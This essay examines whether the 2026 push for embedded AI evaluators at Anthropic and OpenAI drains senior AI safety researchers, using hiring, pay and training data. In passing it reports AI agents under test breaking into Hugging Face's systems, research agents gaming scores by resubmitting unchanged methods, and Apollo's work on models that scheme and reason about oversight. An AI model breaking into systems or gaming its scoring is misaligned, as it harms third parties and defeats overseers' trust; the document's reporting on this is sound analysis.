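METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, an early example of a move from an AI company to an evaluator. In August 2026 she told Business Insider that she would like METR to be many times larger, and that it could raise the money but not find the people. A Chinese summary of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), adds that governments, companies and religious groups had asked METR for help.

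METR's pay is high for a nonprofit, so someone who already wants to do evaluation no longer has to accept an ordinary nonprofit salary. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers between $286,000 and $503,000 a year. In another, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR says that it may pay "much higher" than the stated range for very experienced and exceptional researchers. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, but these companies often give their staff shares as well, so a researcher who joins METR may still be giving up a lot of money.

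An experienced researcher who joins METR from another safety team leaves a gap on that team, so the effect of METR's hiring on the rest of the field depends on where its recruits come from.

METR's account of its recent hiring suggests that many of its new staff did not come from senior posts in other safety teams. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, attributes the hiring to strong interest from candidates and generous donors. The new staff included researchers from top PhD programmes, contractors who already worked on METR's computing infrastructure, and operations and policy staff, among them an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a nonprofit. Hiring a new PhD graduate does not take a teacher from another safety team, but METR has to find someone to train the graduate. As METR grows, it therefore needs more of its senior staff's time for teaching,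 while outside demand for that time is also rising.

Barnes's complaint is compatible with strong interest from candidates if many people apply but few can do the work without close supervision. Teichman's interviewees described hiring across the field this way.

### Borrowing senior researchers

A senior researcher can also work on an evaluation without changing employer. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first, and that OpenAI then invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

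One of the investigators was Ryan Greenblatt, whom Transformer describes as chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The three investigators spent six days on site, or 18 person-days in total. Even with several weeks of analysis afterwards, a loan this short should hardly affect the juniors in a researcher's home team. It is like a very short rotation, except that the researcher keeps the original post.

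The investigation also involved so much material that the three investigators left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The agents let the team cover more material than it could have read itself, but an experienced person still had to judge the results. This fits what Teichman heard about senior engineers and AI-written code.

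### Why demand rose in the autumn of 2026

Only two months before the rush, independent evaluators were in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company with access to its internal systems or staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same. Later that month, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

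In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law setting standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ evaluators, and another creating a register of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require companies to have embedded evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that nearly 30 countries had backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

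These promises all came within about two months and depended on a few small organisations. An army that wanted 1,000 more special forces soldiers could at least spread the increase over several years. The companies and governments that wanted evaluators did not coordinate their plans, and none of them was responsible for checking whether there were enough qualified people to carry out all the plans.

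### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the first large arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

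Six people make up 17 percent of METR's staff of 35, though only 1 percent of a field of 600. If they stay for a year, METR will have committed six person-years to a single company. They are also unlikely to be beginners. Embedded evaluators handle another company's secrets and cannot freely ask outside colleagues for advice, so they probably have to work with less supervision than a new researcher at METR's own office. If so, the six make up more than 17 percent of METR's senior staff.

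METR had tried this on a smaller scale in the first half of 2026, when one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, testing how well the company monitored its AI agents. Six people is a much bigger commitment, because it could take away several of those who would otherwise train the graduates METR has been hiring.

Anthropic's other arrangements rely less on the AI safety field. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the part of an Anthropic risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Biosecurity specialists and consultants can take on some evaluation work without taking a supervisor away from an alignment team.

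### OpenAI's four agreements

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four embedded assessors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, or two person-years in total. Together with METR's team at Anthropic, they make up 12 people, about 2 percent of the field's estimated size in 2025.

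Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the two organisations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which OpenAI expects to last about eight weeks. Anyone who worked on both would spend about 14 weeks on them, so a team of four would use just over one person-year.

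The terms for the other two, METR and Goodfire, describe the work but don't give team sizes, at least in the passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind, and has provisionally agreed with OpenAI on a second assessment. Goodfire will embed researchers who specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire's people may therefore be closer to visiting safety researchers than to auditors, and counting all of them as lost to safety research would exaggerate the shift to evaluation.

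METR now has to find staff for two companies at once. If it also sent six people to OpenAI, about a third of the 35 employees it had in August would be working inside AI companies.

### The limits on who can be embedded

OpenAI must approve each employee of the evaluator, Transluce, before the pilot starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its general protocols for embedded assessors also cover conflicts and "cool off periods", which usually make people wait before they move between a company and the body that checks it.

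These rules have a good purpose. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the two new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. But people who recently worked at an AI company are the most likely to have a conflict and often know best where to look for problems, so strict rules shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators. A long waiting period could also discourage company researchers from joining an evaluator for a year or two, because they could not easily go back.

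### How much access the evaluators get

The staffing demand also depends on how much evaluators are allowed to see. In September Altman promised them "employee-like access", but many researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that assessors had very narrow access and could not read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

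If critics get the wider access they want, evaluators will need more people. A team that can read internal messages and interview anyone has to decide what to follow up, which takes more time and experience than answering a fixed question from a chosen set of records, where the work can be planned in advance. The Hugging Face investigators already had more material than they could read.

Negotiating access also takes senior people's time. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, recalled outside auditors bargaining with the company over small improvements. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the talks. An evaluator's leaders have to handle such talks themselves, and in an organisation of a few dozen people they are also likely to be among its best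 supervisors.

Embedded evaluation also takes up the time of the company's own safety researchers. OpenAI has agreed to let assessors talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, so staff have to explain systems, find records and answer questions. A count of moves to evaluation leaves these people out, even though time spent with assessors leaves them less time for junior colleagues. The loss is probably small while the pilots are short.

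Relations with evaluators can also lead to dismissals. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, dismissing a supervisor leaves a company's safety team with one fewer, just as losing one to an evaluator would.

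### People or money

Laws that require regular audits would need a larger and more permanent workforce than the pilots. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, found that supporters of such laws were already worried about staffing the audits. Under a law Illinois passed in July, outside auditors will check whether AI companies keep their own safety promises. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature in November would go further, requiring a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months.

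If five companies each needed a standing team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, the teams would employ 30 people, nearly as many as METR's whole staff in August. At the top of METR's advertised range, their salaries would total about $15 million a year, which is a lot for a nonprofit but little for the AI industry.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was partly money, because nobody had settled who would pay evaluators. Barnes said money was not the problem for METR. They may both be right, since METR can raise money more easily than less famous evaluators. Transluce is accepting only computing costs, equipment and a place to work from OpenAI for its pilot, so other funders have to pay for its staff's time. More money would let such groups hire, but they would compete with METR for many of the same people.

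Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions or the related questions about how AI companies govern themselves. His own courses teach some of the skills that auditors need, which suggests one way to train more auditors. A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised, and lawyers, accountants and security specialists already do similar work in other industries. An evaluation of catastrophic risk needs people who understand how advanced models behave, who are much more likely to come from AI safety teams. The Massachusetts bill would require three of these evaluations for every compliance audit, so much of the demand it creates would be for the scarcer group.

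Nat Purser, director of US policy at AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, thought a concerted effort could overcome the difficulty. Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress, was working on a bill that would phase in independent auditors and have the government do some of the work in the meantime. A slower start would give evaluators time to train beginners before they had to send experienced people into every company. But the government would need its own experienced evaluators during the transition, and it would probably have to recruit some from the same small field.

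## Whether evaluation work costs AI safety its future senior researchers

A senior researcher who spends four months assessing an AI company's models has less time to supervise beginners and do alignment research. One such absence matters little, but if evaluators keep drawing on the same small group, the field could in a few years have many people who can run an experiment but too few who can lead a research team.

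This worry is mostly an inference from the shortage of supervisors that MATS Research reported from its interviews. That shortage already existed before the rush for evaluators in the autumn of 2026, so the field had few supervisors to spare when the rush began.

### The cost of one assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much Anthropic's own AI models were speeding up its research, gives a rough idea of the staff time evaluation work takes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a weaker source than METR itself, the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year.

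In the staffing model, 100 senior people produced 12 successors a year. At that rate, an assessment that takes half a person-year away from teaching reduces the number of future senior researchers by about 0.06, so about 16 such assessments would reduce it by one. This assumes that everyone on the team was senior and would otherwise have been teaching, so the true loss is probably smaller.

However, METR plans to do many more. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each AI company periodically and combine the results into a judgement on the whole industry. If METR assessed five companies four times a year on the same scale, the work would take between 10 and 11 person-years annually, and the field would lose slightly more than one future senior researcher for each year it continued. That is a small loss for a field of several hundred people, but the work would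 occupy almost a third of the staff METR had in August, and most of the juniors who went untaught would be METR's own.

Anthropic also gave up staff time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR, which believed the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely were the company's best-informed researchers on measuring the acceleration of AI R&D. They met METR often and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data. They might have done some of this work anyway, since Anthropic was planning its own report on the same question.

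### Whether evaluators train people too

Evaluation organisations also employ junior researchers, so a senior researcher who joins one may go on teaching. METR seems to want this. In an advertisement for researchers, it asks for a team lead with experience of "hiring and developing researchers" and expects them to invest in their team members' growth. This is evidence of what METR intends, but staff records would be needed to show how many researchers it has developed.

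The METR team studies whether a model that could cause a catastrophe would be likely to do so. METR planned to hire the team's leader before its other researchers, presumably so that juniors would not be left without a supervisor. But if the leader comes from an alignment team, the juniors there lose their supervisor immediately, before METR has hired any juniors for its own team.

AI safety gains a supervisor without losing one if the new leader comes from a team at an AI company that works on making models more capable. Hiring from a company's safety team, however, takes as much from alignment research as hiring from a nonprofit would. People can also move the other way, though according to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down.

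Confidentiality may limit how much juniors learn from embedded work. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anyone outside the approved team can therefore read the conclusion but only part of the reasoning, and beginners learn a good deal from seeing how an expert got from the evidence to a conclusion.

### Decisions that cannot wait

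Supporters of evaluation can accept that it displaces some teaching and argue that the results justify the loss, because judgements about current models are needed before today's juniors become senior researchers. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February account of the risks of automating AI research and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey on model use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was more favourable to the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

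The value of such a finding depends on who can use it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If so, the company's leaders learned less from the assessment than outsiders did. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had also agreed to a check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, then dropped it midway. With fewer redactions and the full set of checks, the public would have learned more from the same six months of staff time.

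Until recently, evaluators could not have used many more senior people. In an online discussion some years ago, someone writing on METR's behalf said it was somewhat short of capacity but that companies' reluctance to share access was a bigger obstacle. By November 2026 METR was reporting "unprecedented access to internal data" at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and Beth Barnes was saying that METR could raise money but not find people. Access is still narrow at OpenAI, but where companies grant it, the number of experienced evaluators now limits how much they can examine.

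### Apollo Research's change of priorities

Apollo Research, known for testing whether AI models scheme (covertly pursue a hidden objective), had to choose between evaluation and longer-term research. It announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that its research had shifted to the "Science of Scheming" and that evaluations were now its second priority.

Apollo's main reason was that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. It wanted to know whether future models will have harmful preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. It was studying, for example, whether the problem grows when developers train models on longer tasks by rewarding success. It also expected scheming to become harder to detect as models get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

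This supports one premise of the worry, that evaluation and research compete for the same people. Apollo's leaders evidently thought the balance between the two was wrong. But their reasons were scientific, and they did not present the change as a way to train more researchers.

The decision also shows that the two kinds of work depend on each other. Apollo kept evaluation campaigns "central to the agenda" because its researchers need to observe the most advanced models. It had already found models that reasoned at length about how people were overseeing them, which its researchers could then study. Someone who spends a few months on evaluations may therefore come back with better research questions, much as the Seedcorn crews came back with experience of the Poseidon.

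Six months later, Apollo agreed to send six people to OpenAI for four months. This could reverse the May decision, depending on what they do there. Apollo was also building monitoring software, opening an office in Washington and hoping to expand its San Francisco office from three people to more than ten. Each of these projects needs experienced leaders, so evaluation is only one of the demands on Apollo's senior staff.

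### Engineers from outside the field

Losing future senior researchers would matter less if AI safety could recruit experienced people from elsewhere. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, searched IT consultancies for such people. They found 403 firms offering machine-learning services, with nearly 3.3 million employees in total, and used keyword searches and language models to pick out LinkedIn profiles that suggested strong technical research skills. Their central estimate was 1,121 suitable people, with an 80 percent confidence range of 252 to 3,165.

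Even the low figure is large compared with a field of about 600, but the method is imprecise. When the team tested it on 585 profiles that two people had rated by hand, it identified 79 percent of the suitable ones and wrongly accepted about 7 percent of the others. Perhaps only one employee in 3,000 is suitable, so the wrongly accepted profiles would far outnumber the right ones, and the total depends heavily on the assumptions the team used to correct for these errors. The method can also miss people. It found only nine research staff among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which Schons and colleagues call implausibly low.

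They also ran a practical test in July and August 2025. Of the 97 companies they approached, 20 applied and eight took part. Each had three days to extend an existing code base with a method for making an AI model forget selected knowledge. Three companies scored above 90 percent, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed. The participants had chosen to apply, and many of the 97 were not on the list of consultancies, so the pass rate is a poor guide to the sector. AI agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 30 and 40 percent on the same task, but much stronger models have since appeared.

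Even highly competent consultancies preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what the work should achieve and direct it. Consultants can add to the pool of engineers, but they need the same senior people that juniors need. They may take up less of those people's time than juniors do, because experienced engineers can work from a clear brief, which beginners often cannot do. An evaluator could hire consultants to build test software while its own staff supervise juniors, which would relieve the shortage of supervisors for a while without producing new ones.

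### How long human researchers will be needed

Training takes years to produce senior researchers, so the harm from neglecting it depends on how long the field will need human researchers. In the staffing model, when a senior person teaches nobody for a year, the organisation ends up with 0.12 fewer successors. A successor would have qualified four years later and then stayed ten years on average. The next table shows how much senior work is lost, depending on when AI takes over that work. It leaves out the people those successors would have trained.

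| When AI takes over senior research work | Senior person-years lost for each year without teaching |
|---|---|
| In five years | 0.1 |
| In ten years | 0.6 |
| Never | 1.2 |

The year spent on evaluation provides one senior person-year now. This is a bet that AI will take over soon, similar to the bet on a short war that Japan's navy lost. If AI takes over in five years, the field gives up very little in return. If it never does, the field loses more than it gains, unless work done now is worth more than work done later.

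METR's November assessment is some evidence for a short period. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. But AI was mainly assisting people, and human researchers remained in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR found such estimates hard to interpret.

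### Automated alignment research

Those findings concern research that makes models more capable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. They chose ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and had five agents at a time work on each for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, ran the training for about half an hour and received a score. It then tried again with access to the other agents' results.

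For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted ideas for seven faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150. Starting agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

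However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Their agents also worked only on faults that existing tests can measure. The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of the attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

If these results hold up, the field will need fewer people to propose and run routine experiments, the work from which many juniors now learn, but it may need more people who can build good tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and humans then refine those methods. Without a test, the agents have nothing to improve. Evaluators build such tests, so moving researchers into evaluation could prepare them for the alignment research that humans would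 still do.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, give reasons to expect that research done by AI systems will be difficult to judge. In their view, alignment research depends on questions that have no clear test and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as whether good behaviour in an experiment will continue in real use. People make mistakes on these questions too, but developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistake, so ten studies that appear to confirm each other could all be wrong for the same reason.

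Bowkis and colleagues write about errors rather than staffing, but if agents produce far more research and its errors are harder to find, the field will probably need more experienced reviewers, at least in the early stages, when people still make most of the important judgements. In that case the last row of the table is closer to the truth for reviewers, even if AI soon runs most experiments. Extra staff would help only to a limited extent, because senior people share some of the flaws in judgement described by Bowkis and colleagues. They instead propose better ways to train and oversee the agents.

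### The work that pays for training

AI could also remove the reason to take on juniors. Employers hesitate to teach skills that juniors can take to a rival, so juniors usually do useful routine work in return for their training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that can bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has less reason to employ the first-year lawyer.

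*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain. In the model, an expert teaches an apprentice who cannot pay in money, now or later, so the expert spreads the lessons out and keeps the proceeds of the apprentice's work in the meantime. The effect of AI depends on the ratio *G*/*A*, where *G* is the output of a fully trained person and *A* is the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the expert as before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether.

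A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. The apprentice works unpaid and will leave once the skills already learned are worth more than waiting for the rest. Without AI, the most profitable plan for the expert is to start by teaching enough for the apprentice to produce *G*/*e*, then release the rest over a fixed period *T*. If AI can already produce more than *G*/*e*, the expert has to give away more knowledge at the start to make the apprentice useful. The period then shrinks to

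*T* × ln(*G*/*A*)

Suppose *T* is four years. If a trained person produces twice as much as a novice who only just outperforms AI, training lasts 2.8 years and the expert's profit falls by 6 percent. If a trained person produces only 1.2 times as much, training lasts about nine months and profit falls by 59 percent. The apprentice still learns everything, and sooner, so the shorter period is not itself a loss. But an expert with so little to gain may not take on an apprentice. AI may also make trained people more productive, which raises *G*. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026), a business school publication, that it is "a race between the two".

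AI safety fits this model only partly. Donors pay for many of the fellowships, and they can support training that benefits the whole field even if the trainee later joins another organisation. But donors cannot supply supervisors' time. A senior researcher who can run an agent for $4 an hour may find a beginner less useful than before, and may then need another reason to teach, such as a grant condition.

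### Records that would show a drain

Nobody can yet observe the effect of the autumn's agreements on the number of senior researchers, but several records would show whether the field was heading for a shortage.

| Record | Sign of a drain | When it could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Previous jobs of evaluators' senior recruits | Most supervised juniors on alignment teams | Immediately |
| Hours of supervision each junior receives | They fall after a senior colleague leaves | Within months |
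| Trainees per senior researcher | Teams that lose a senior person stop taking on juniors | Within a year |
| Juniors in supervised posts at evaluators | The number stays flat while evaluators hire senior people | One to two years |
| Researchers who lead a team for the first time | Fewer each year, compared with the number who started several years earlier | Three to five years |

The number of trainees per senior researcher is hard to interpret without data on hours of supervision. A fall could mean that a team has stopped training people, while a rise could mean that the remaining supervisors have more juniors than they can teach. The count of new research leads should exclude people who already led a team elsewhere, because their moves don't increase the total supply of leads.

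An organisation that gives routine experiments to AI agents may hire fewer juniors even if none of its senior staff leave. Comparing teams that lost a supervisor to evaluation with similar teams that did not would help to separate the effect of AI from the effect of losing supervisors, because both groups have access to much the same AI. MATS Research already tracks what its former fellows do next, and funders could ask the organisations they support for the other data needed. They would need to start soon, while managers still remember who supervised whom before the agreements began.
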